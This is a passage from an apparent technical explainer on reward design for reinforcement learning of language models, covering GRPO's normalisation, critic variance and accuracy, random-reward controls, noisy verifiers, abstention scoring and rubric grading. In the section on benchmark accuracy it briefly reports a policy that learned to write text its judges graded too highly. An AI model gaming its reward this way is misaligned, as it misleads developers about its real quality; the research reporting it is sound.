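| Reward | Minus the mean | Divided by the standard deviation | Closer reward | Minus the mean | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.82 | 0.501 | −0.001 | −0.82 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.82 | 0.501 | −0.001 | −0.82 |
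| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.502 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | +1.63 | 0.504 | +0.002 | +1.63 |

After the division, both groups affect the policy equally strongly. A difference of 0.003 between two answers may be only a quirk of the critic, but the policy learns from it as if one answer were four times as good as the other.

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the second group's advantages stay at −0.001, −0.001, 0 and +0.002 and barely change the policy. RLOO compares each answer's score with the average score of the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this is equivalent to subtracting the whole group's average, apart from a constant factor, which is 4/3 for a group of four. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) adds DAPO to the comparison. DAPO discards groups whose standard deviation is zero.

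### When the division does harm

Pass/fail rewards limit how much dividing by the standard deviation can inflate score differences. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one fail, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so the scale varies by a factor of at most 1.51. Lambert notes that the division still gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

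Graded rewards have no such limit. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers a recommendation system whose reward is the share of people who named a recommended item. If one list in a group contains an item that one person out of 40 named, and the other lists score zero, the division gives that list the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One 3-billion-parameter model became unstable when trained this way, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47. A 2-billion-parameter model trained normally once the researchers also controlled length, so the instability is a worst case, not the usual outcome.

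*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why dividing scores by their group's standard deviation can amplify noise. It treats each score as true quality plus noise, so the variance of a group's scores is roughly the sum of the two variances. If the answers are about equally good, most of the standard deviation comes from noise, and dividing by it makes the noise as strong a training signal as real differences in quality would be. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that the minimum error in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards.

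Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 chat prompts with a scalar reward model. Leaving out the division raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 61.1% to 68.1%. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with exact pass/fail rewards. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little effect in mathematics, where four variants of GRPO ended between 49.7% and 53.7% accuracy, but those runs used a 1-billion-parameter model and lasted only 80 steps. The evidence favours leaving out the division when the critic's scores are noisy and close together, which is common with reward models.

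The division can also spoil a proper scoring rule. Suppose a certain kind of event happens 70% of the time, and a policy's forecasts vary slightly around 0.7. When the event happens, a forecast 0.01 higher improves the Brier score by about 0.006. When it doesn't, the same change worsens the score by about 0.014. The two effects cancel when weighted by how often each case occurs (0.7 × 0.006 = 0.3 × 0.014), so the forecasts stay at 0.7. The division makes both effects the same size, and since higher forecasts are rewarded 70% of the time, the forecasts drift towards certainty. *AlphaBet* (2026) reports this kind of drift in practice. A model trained to forecast events became overconfident with the division, under both the Brier and the logarithmic score, though its choice of the most likely outcome was about as accurate as without the division.

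### Steering word by word

A critic can also act while the generator is writing. Before each word, the generator assigns probabilities to a list of candidates. The critic scores the text so far with each candidate added, and the program multiplies each candidate's probability by $e^{s/\beta}$, where *s* is the score, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller β gives the scores more influence. Say the generator has written "The initial dose is" and gives 60% to "780" and 40% to "150", and the critic scores the two continuations 0.3 and 0.9. The probability of "150" rises to 93% with β at 0.2, but only to 47% with β at 2.

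When a critic scores candidates for each next word, its scores need a suitable scale as well as the right order, though adding the same amount to every candidate's score would change nothing. The critic also has to predict from unfinished text how good the complete answer will be, and a critic trained only on complete answers hasn't been trained to do this. Scoring each word also takes many more judgements. Checking ten candidates at each of 800 words takes 8,000, whereas choosing the best of four complete answers takes four.

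### Why benchmark accuracy predicts training poorly

Developers usually choose a critic by its accuracy on a benchmark of answer pairs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark predicted best-of-N results well. For reinforcement learning, it concluded that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, because results also depend on the training set-up.

Two critics with similar accuracy can have opposite effects on the model they help train. *R-Align* (2026) compares two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that performed about equally well on three benchmarks. Each helped train the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same conditions, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

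Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a larger one, which then served as the standard. On a measure of agreement with the standard, where 100 is perfect, a 14-billion-parameter judge that graded without reasoning scored 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first scored 85.9. The standard judge eventually gave lower grades to policies trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge, but much higher grades to a policy trained with the smaller one. The small difference in agreement did not predict such different training results. The policy with the high grades had learned to write text that both judges graded too highly, so its grades do not mean that it wrote good answers.

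One reason for the mismatch is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues study the variance of a critic's scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that when this variance is low, the policy improves slowly, whatever the critic's accuracy. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows in proportion to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

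so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this minimum by ten. The result is for training without GRPO's division, which would enlarge the weak signal but also any noise in it.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, using an existing reward model as the "true" reward. Five learned critics differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself. A sixth critic used the true reward's scores squeezed closer together, with their ranking unchanged. The researchers put all the critics on the same overall scale. The table shows three of the learned critics, the squeezed critic and the true reward.

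| Critic | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the benchmark dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with a perfectly accurate critic whose scores were squeezed close together raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate critics. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with one learned critic even worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of the two had the strongest correlation, at 0.94.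 These figures are rough because there were so few critics, and the negative one partly reflects the decision to include the squeezed critic.

High variance in a critic's scores does not make up for inaccuracy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in its own scores, but this did not carry over to the true reward. In the first experiment, the learned critics' early lead also did not last. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. The best critic also differed between policies, because a critic may separate one model's answers well but give another's nearly identical scores. No single ranking of critics therefore works for every generator, and developers need to measure accuracy and variance on answers from the model they intend to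 train.

### Improvement without information from the critic

A policy can improve during training without learning from the critic. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

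Before training on random rewards, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, without running it. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. The training raised the share of solutions with code to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this useful habit, mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the weak and meaningless rewards changed Qwen's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

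Researchers still disagree about why random rewards should strengthen a model's existing habits. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Because the limit is relative, a 20% limit lets a token with a probability of 1% rise only to 1.2%, while one at 85% can rise to 100%. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. Other researchers suspect that Qwen had already seen the test problems.

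Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that training with random rewards could improve accuracy on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised test questions cannot fully explain the gains. They took two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of its general training and one from shortly afterwards, when it had begun training on more selective data. Both versions then trained on the same two sets of answers with the same random rewards. On the set written by the later version, the earlier version gained an average of 2.9 points over 16 runs and the later version gained 13.7. On the other set, the later version gained only 4.5 points on average, although the best run raised its accuracy from 13.5% to 80.0%. The outcome therefore depended heavily on the model's earlier training and on chance differences between runs.

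Random rewards are usually much less helpful than accurate ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning down. In one of those studies, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when there were no errors. When they reversed the rewards for half the questions, which removes all information on average, the model did not learn.

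These results make random rewards a useful control. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for correct answers produced a 29.1-point gain, and random rewards produced nearly three quarters as much. A developer who looked only at the first result would credit the correct answers with the whole gain. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including such controls and testing methods on several model families. The same check works for a critic that scores essays or advice. The developer repeats the training with the critic's scores shuffled among the answers to each prompt, which preserves the spread of scores but removes the information about which answer is better.

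## Pass/fail and graded scores

A pass/fail critic gives a text 1 or 0. Two rates describe its accuracy: *t*, the share of good texts it passes, and *f*, the share of bad texts it passes by mistake. If a share *p* of the generator's texts are good, the average reward is

$$tp + f(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average. Only the second term depends on the quality of the texts. If the generator raises its share of good texts by ten percentage points, the average reward rises by 10 × (*t* − *f*) points. The difference *t* − *f*, called Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect critic, 0 for one that passes good and bad texts equally often, and negative for one that passes bad texts more often.

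Developers who filter texts need a different measure, the share of passed texts that are good. This depends heavily on how many texts were good before filtering. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers to hard questions, 100 of them good, and the critic passes 95% of good answers (*t* = 0.95) and 10% of bad ones (*f* = 0.10). It passes 95 good answers and 90 bad ones, so only 51% of the passed answers are good. Lowering *f* to 0.01 reduces the bad answers passed to 9 and raises the good share to 91%, while *t* − *f* rises only from 0.85 to 0.94. The improvement therefore helps a developer who filters training examples far more than the formula suggests it helps reinforcement learning.

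Gupta and Joshi collect measured error rates for critics that check mathematics. The last column of the table shows the result of applying these rates to a generator that is right 10% of the time.

| Critic | *t* | *f* | *t* − *f* | Good share of passed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 100% |
| Language model as verifier | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 22% |
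| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 77% |

The last two critics have similar values of *t* − *f*, but only one makes a usable filter. The reward model's figures come from a test with artificially corrupted wrong answers, so its errors on a real generator's answers may differ.

The rates also change with the generator and the problem. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier without reference answers wrongly passed 32% of a weak generator's bad answers and 83% of a strong generator's. It rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Rates measured once before training can therefore be badly out of date by the end.

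### Training on verdicts that are sometimes wrong

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the role of *t* − *f* directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some of the unit-test verdicts. The table shows accuracy on new problems after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. The last column shows the change expected if gains were exactly proportional to *t* − *f*.

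| *t* − *f* | Bad programs passed | Good programs rejected | Final accuracy | Change (points) | Proportional change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 | +5.6 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 | +2.4 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 | +2.4 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 | −0.8 |

The formula fits the positive values well and gets the direction right for the negative one, but the collapse in the last row is far larger than proportionality implies. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer answers, which the software cuts off and scores as zero, further lowering the effective *t* − *f*.

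The two rows at 0.3 differ because GRPO divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of good answers therefore exceeds that of bad ones by (*t* − *f*)/σ. At the model's starting accuracy of about 13%, the critic that rejects 70% of good programs passes about 4% of all programs, so σ is 0.19 and the gap is 1.56. The critic that passes 70% of bad programs passes 74% of all programs, so σ is 0.44 and the gap is 0.68. On hard problems, false passes therefore weaken the signal more than false rejections do. The difference is smaller in finite groups, because with a 4% pass rate most groups of eight would contain no passes.

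According to the same analysis, random errors slow training without changing where it ends, as long as *t* − *f* is positive. Two passes through the data are too few to confirm that. The conclusion fails once developers add a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back toward the starting model. The policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward, so a weaker reward leaves it closer to the starting model.

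Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a smaller drop in performance. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems and, with a set probability, reversed the verdicts for a whole group of answers. With correct verdicts, the model scored 0.890 late in training. Reversing 20% of groups, which cuts *t* − *f* to 0.6, lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. This may be because the runs lasted long enough for the models that learned more slowly to catch up. With only 90 test problems, though, the 95% interval for the change at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

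The same error rate can harm training more or less depending on how the errors are distributed. When Plesner and colleagues reversed all the results in 10% of groups, the model finished at 0.883, against 0.884 without errors. It finished at 0.863 when they reversed the results for 10% of individual answers, and at 0.852 when they reversed 10% of individual test results. Reversing a whole group reverses all its advantages, but the other 90% of groups are unaffected. When errors are spread across individual answers, a group of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one wrong verdict. Some settings had only one or two runs, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

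Other results fit the formula badly. Gupta and Joshi note that in the study where Qwen2.5-7B tolerated 40% of the rewards being reversed, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, though *t* − *f* was still 0.4. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that random reversals are a poor model of real errors, because a real checker is usually a fixed program, so a mistake in its answer key produces the same wrong verdict every time. When the wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys and by 9.8 points when all the keys were supposed to be wrong. About 16% of the supposedly wrong keys turned out to be correct, so the true damage may be somewhat larger.

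A developer who knows both error rates can correct the reward to (*r* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*), where *r* is the original reward, *t* is the rate at which good answers pass and *f* is the rate at which bad ones do. The corrected reward averages 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction, so corrections of this kind have to be applied after normalisation. In experiments with real verifiers, Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward. But when wrong answer keys were drawn from the model's own mistakes, a correction failed even with the true error rates. These results all concern errors that the policy cannot learn to trigger, which are less serious than those it can.

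### Groups that all pass or all fail

Even a perfect pass/fail critic leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from when all the answers to a prompt get the same verdict. If each answer is good with probability *p*, the chance of this in a group of *G* is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Chance that one answer is good | Same verdict, group of 8 | Same verdict, group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
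| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |

The figures for 90%, 95% and 99% match those for 10%, 5% and 1%. A group of eight is more likely than not to be wasted when the model's success rate on the prompt is below about 8% or above about 92%. Bay and Yearick show that between those rates, the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the verdicts, which is largest when half the answers pass.

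Groups of answers often provide no training signal. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that all 16 answers failed in nearly 45% of groups early in training and about 35% at the end. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), 85% of groups provided no signal at the worst point.

When every answer in a group fails, scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 doesn't help, because the group's average is then −1 and the differences from it are still zero. *Beyond Variance* (2026), which makes this point, argues that such groups can be frequent without doing harm, since training skips them. Skipping them does leave the model's weights unharmed, but the developer has still spent compute generating the answers, and the failures fall on the prompts where the model has most to learn. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems on which every answer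 failed had a correlation of −0.86 with performance across training checkpoints. The correlation alone doesn't show that the failed groups caused the weaker performance, because a weaker model would also fail more problems.

When every answer in a group is bad, the group should have no effect on training, but an imperfect critic can pass a bad answer and reinforce it. If the critic passes 10% of bad answers, there is a 57% chance that it passes at least one in a group of eight. When it passes exactly one, standard GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each. Random mistakes largely cancel out because they favour a different answer each time, but a critic that consistently passes the same kind of bad answer trains the policy to write it.

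Developers can draw new answers or prompts until the scores within a group differ, as DAPO does, or predict which prompts will be uninformative and skip them. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists these methods along with RL-ZVP, which builds a training signal from how uncertain the policy was about each token. None of them identifies the least bad of eight failed answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, recommends either skipping groups whose answers all get the same score or using a graded reward. It also advises developers to track the share of such groups from the first step, because the range of useful prompts narrows as the model improves.

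### Why pass/fail rewards guessing

A rule that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while abstaining scores 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under such a rule, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined used pass/fail grading and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

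The remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *c*/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the confidence the developer wants the model to have before it answers. A model with a probability *q* of being right can expect

$$q - (1-q)\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{q-c}{1-c}$$

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence *q* is greater than the threshold *c*. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at a threshold of 0.9. A model that is 60% sure of a bicarbonate dose would expect +0.2 for answering at the lower threshold and −3 at the higher one. At the higher threshold, it should say that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends stating the threshold in the prompt, as some school examinations do, so that one model can adapt to different stakes.

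Other scores can produce the same threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) multiplies all three scores by 1 − *c*, so a right answer earns 1 − *c* and a wrong one loses *c*. A developer can also leave wrong answers at 0 and give *c* for abstaining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains a search agent with a separate abstention score for each question, starting from the chance that an earlier version of the model would get the question wrong. Before further adjustments, abstaining earns about 0.8 on a question the earlier model answered correctly 20% of the time, and 0.2 on one it answered correctly 80% of the time. An upper limit on the abstention score keeps the model from giving up too early on hard questions.

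The critic's own errors shift the threshold. A verifier passes an answer with probability *f* + (*t* − *f*)*q*, so answering pays when

$$q > \frac{c-f}{t-f}$$

With the language-model verifier from the table of error rates, a nominal threshold of 50% becomes an effective threshold of 33%. At a nominal threshold of 90%, answering scores worse on average than abstaining, even when the model is certain of its answer, because this verifier passes only 84% of correct answers.

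Training with GRPO can also hide the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this problem to the division by the standard deviation of each group's scores. In a group with four wrong answers and four abstentions, for example, each wrong answer scores −1 at a threshold of 0.5 and −9 at a threshold of 0.9, but its advantage after the division is −1 in both cases. Only groups that contain all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve any information about the size of the penalty, and such groups were rare. An earlier attempt to train one model for many thresholds had produced a model that ignored the thresholds.

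He and colleagues removed the division, which created the opposite problem, because prompts with high thresholds then have such large penalties that they can dominate training. They therefore multiplied all the rewards for a prompt by (1 − *c*)ᵇ and raised *b* gradually from 0 to 1. This shrinks the largest penalties without changing the threshold. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to respond to the threshold. As the requested confidence rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its abstentions increased from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points below the 90% requested.

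A scoring rule that rewards abstaining can discourage guessing, but the model must also be able to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could cut wrong answers substantially without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### Choosing a grading scale

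A graded score can show that one failed answer is better than another, but the developer has to choose a scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six language models rated the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on every scale. Raters could give fractional scores, such as 3.5 out of 5.

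The measure of agreement, the intraclass correlation coefficient, is 1 when raters give identical scores. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one rater is consistently more generous than another. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805). The next table shows results for each benchmark on the 0–5 scale. "Reliability" is the intraclass correlation for the average score of a whole panel of twelve people or six models.

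| Benchmark | What the raters judged | Human reliability | Model reliability | Human–model agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | similarity of sentences | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.905 |
| ToxiGen | toxicity | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.862 |
| MoralChoice | moral choices | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.891 |
| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.565 |
| MT-Bench | open-ended answers | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.517 |
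| SummEval | summaries | 0.930 | 0.573 | 0.582 |

The models agreed almost perfectly on sentence similarity and toxicity, but much less on open-ended answers and summaries, which are the texts that most need a critic. The model panel's reliability over all 150 items was 0.944, which doesn't reflect the weaker agreement on answers and summaries.

Part of the gap between people and models comes from the panel sizes, because the average of twelve raters is steadier than the average of six. The standard conversion to a single rater gives about 0.53 for a person and 0.18 for a model on SummEval. On ToxiGen it gives 0.63 for a person and 0.81 for a model. The models were more consistent than people on ToxiGen, where the task was well defined, but much less consistent on SummEval, where it was not.

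The 0–5 scale has a modest advantage. It gave the best human–model agreement on four of the six benchmarks, while 0–100 was best for sentence similarity and 0–10 for MT-Bench. With 25 items per benchmark, some of these differences could be due to chance. Li and colleagues did not test a pass/fail or three-grade scale, so their result doesn't show whether to use one. The result matters most to developers who use a fixed cut-off, because scoring every response too high by the same amount doesn't affect best-of-N or GRPO.

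Scores on different scales are not interchangeable. When the same model rated the same items on all three scales, its rescaled scores agreed almost perfectly on MoralChoice, where average agreement across models was 0.958. On MT-Bench, average agreement was 0.740, and the smallest model's was 0.479. Changing the scale partway through a project can therefore change which open-ended answers score highest.

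### Is a middle grade worth keeping?

The smallest extension of pass/fail scoring adds a third grade for criteria that a text partly meets. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, argues for keeping this grade because pass/fail verdicts can hide changes in the critic's scores. Cole models each verdict as a comparison of an unreported score with a cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off for a full pass is 0.7 and the unreported scores follow a bell curve. Training raises their average from 0.8 to 0.9 and their standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.4. The average is half a standard deviation above the cut-off both before and after training, so the pass rate stays the same. But the share of scores above a second cut-off at 0.5, for a partial pass, falls from about 93% to 84%.

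| Grade | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully met | 69% | 69% |
| Partly met | 24% | 15% |
| Not met | 7% | 16% |

The theorem covers any number of criteria at once. Let the scores have means μ and covariance matrix Σ before the change, μ′ and Σ′ after it, and let τ be the pass cut-offs. If the scores are jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve in several dimensions, all the pass/fail verdicts have the same joint distribution exactly when

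$$\mu' - \tau = D(\mu - \tau), \qquad \Sigma' = D\Sigma D$$

where *D* stretches or squeezes each criterion's scores around its cut-off by some positive factor. A second fixed cut-off forces that factor to be 1, so no hidden stretch remains. Three grades are enough for this, and more grades remove no further ambiguity of the same kind.

Cole artificially stretched the scores that a 27-billion-parameter judge gave to mathematics and science answers on seven criteria. All 14 stretches, one for each criterion on each dataset, were undetectable with pass/fail verdicts but detectable with three grades. With 1,024 answers, a statistical test detected a stretch by a factor of 1.5 at least 96.5% of the time. The test used the exact score distributions before and after the stretch, which a developer would not have.

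Some changes in a generator stay hidden no matter how many grades the critic gives. If the generator learns a style that raises its score on every criterion in proportion to how strongly that criterion tracks general quality, the scores look the same as they would after real improvement. Cole constructed two policies with identical grades on all seven criteria, but their implied accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Developers need outside evidence, such as answers with known correctness, to tell such policies apart.

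The theorem also assumes that the cut-offs stay fixed, but Cole found that they drifted in both subjects. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, Cole's model of ordinary improvement described the changes during training less well than assuming no change. The searches found no naturally occurring policy that was perfectly hidden from the grades. The work establishes that a third grade can help a developer notice a change in the scores, but not whether rewarding that grade produces a better generator.

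StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes trying a three-grade scale and then dropping the middle grade. StepFun was training a 32-billion-parameter agent to write research reports, and a critic checked each report against a list of criteria. At first, "fully satisfied" earned 1, "partially satisfied" 0.5 and "not satisfied" 0. Strong judges agreed less with one another, and with human experts, about "partially satisfied" than about the other grades, and the team feared that this would make the reward unstable. It therefore merged the middle grade into whichever of the other two was stricter. A desirable feature earned credit only if the report fully had it, and a fault counted against the report even if it was only partly present.

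StepFun explains the change without giving agreement rates, so the size of the problem is unclear. The result also concerns single criteria. A report's total reward still combined many weighted verdicts, so two imperfect reports could get different scores. If a developer used one strict verdict for a whole report, imperfect reports would all get the same failing score, which would bring back the problem of groups that all fail.

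Cole used one fixed judge and studied what could be learned from its grades, while StepFun compared several judges and experts and worried about what a model would learn from training on the grades. If judges cannot agree on where "partly met" begins, the second cut-off may be too inconsistent for Cole's purpose as well. If a single judge applies it consistently, keeping the "partly met" grade has little downside. A developer can also record all three grades for monitoring but train on only two.

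A small labelled sample can show whether half credit for the middle grade improves the reward, compared with a strict rule that gives that grade no credit. Half credit widens the gap between the average scores of good and bad texts if good texts get the middle grade more often, and narrows it if bad texts do. The change is half the difference between the two rates. For example, suppose a critic gives full marks to 80% of good texts and 10% of bad ones, and the middle grade to 15% of good texts and 50% of bad ones. The gap is 0.70 under the strict rule and 0.525 with half credit. If the critic instead gives full marks to 50% of good texts and 10% of bad ones, and the middle grade to 40% of good texts and 20% of bad ones, half credit widens the gap from 0.40 to 0.50.

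## Scoring against a rubric

To score an answer against a rubric, a verifier gives a verdict on each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one number. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for a fault it should avoid. The usual formula adds the weights of the desired criteria that the answer meets to those of the faults it avoids, ignoring minus signs, and divides by the total:

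$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{\text{desired, met}} w_i + \sum_{\text{faults, avoided}} |w_i|}{\sum_{\text{all}} |w_i|}$$

Take a rubric with three desired criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, and one fault weighted −4. The total weight is 14.

| Answer | Usual formula | Subtracting faults instead |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the first and third criteria, avoids the fault | (5 + 2 + 4) / 14 = 0.79 | (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.70 |
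| Meets all three, commits the fault | (5 + 3 + 2) / 14 = 0.71 | (10 − 4) / 10 = 0.60 |
| Does nothing | 4 / 14 = 0.29 | 0 / 10 = 0 |

An empty answer still scores 0.29 because it avoids the fault. The last column uses an alternative formula that subtracts the weights of faults and divides by the positive weights alone, so an empty answer scores zero. Both formulas rank the answers to a prompt in the same order, so best-of-N would pick the same answer under either. Standard GRPO would also compute the same advantages. The choice matters when developers apply one cut-off to many prompts, because under the usual formula an empty answer scores higher on a rubric that lists many faults.

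*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes a judge with a third verdict, "not applicable", for criteria about situations that never arose. A developer could leave these criteria out of both sums, which would also remove the free credit.

### Who writes the criteria

Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. Expert criteria can also serve as a training reward. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on instructions with an average of 7.4 expert-checked criteria each. On 81 held-out prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model, so these gains are probably a little too high.

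Few developers can pay experts to write a rubric for every training prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, using each question's reference answer as a guide. The models label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In the rubric for a question about bicarbonate dosing, the correct formula and the dose of about 150 mEq are essential, with a weight of 5 each. An explanation of why the first dose is only partial has a weight of 4.

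A good criterion contains the facts that the verifier needs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, tell their rubric writer to write that the answer mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa, not that it "mentions the capital city of Canada". Each criterion should also cover a single point, and no two should penalize the same error. The bicarbonate rubric breaks the last rule because it has a pitfall, weighted −1, for not mentioning the risk of rapid overcorrection, which the criterion on partial dosing already covers. The instructions in *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) would rule out this pitfall, because they require a negative criterion to describe an observable fault and not just the absence of something good.

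A model can also write criteria from draft answers. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of writing a checklist. In the first, a model turned the user's instruction into yes/no questions. In the second, it also received answers of varying quality and listed the ways an answer could fail. In a manual check of 50 instructions, the researchers preferred the second kind in 56% of cases and the first in 38%. The second kind also led to better training results. On FollowBench, which tests instructions with several constraints, the model trained with the second kind met every constraint 75.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the model trained with the first.

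Other developers train a model to write rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained one with reinforcement learning, then trained research agents on its rubrics. Those agents did better than agents trained on general human-written criteria or on rubrics from GPT-5. *Writer-R1* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write criteria for creative and other open-ended writing. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's answers scored 0.864 when it revised them using these criteria, compared with 0.838 when it used human-curated ones.

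Criteria written by language models tend to be too lenient. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, compared 200 human-revised rubrics with versions written by three models. The human-revised rubrics were generally stricter, mainly because people had tightened vague or overly permissive criteria.

### What the rubric adds

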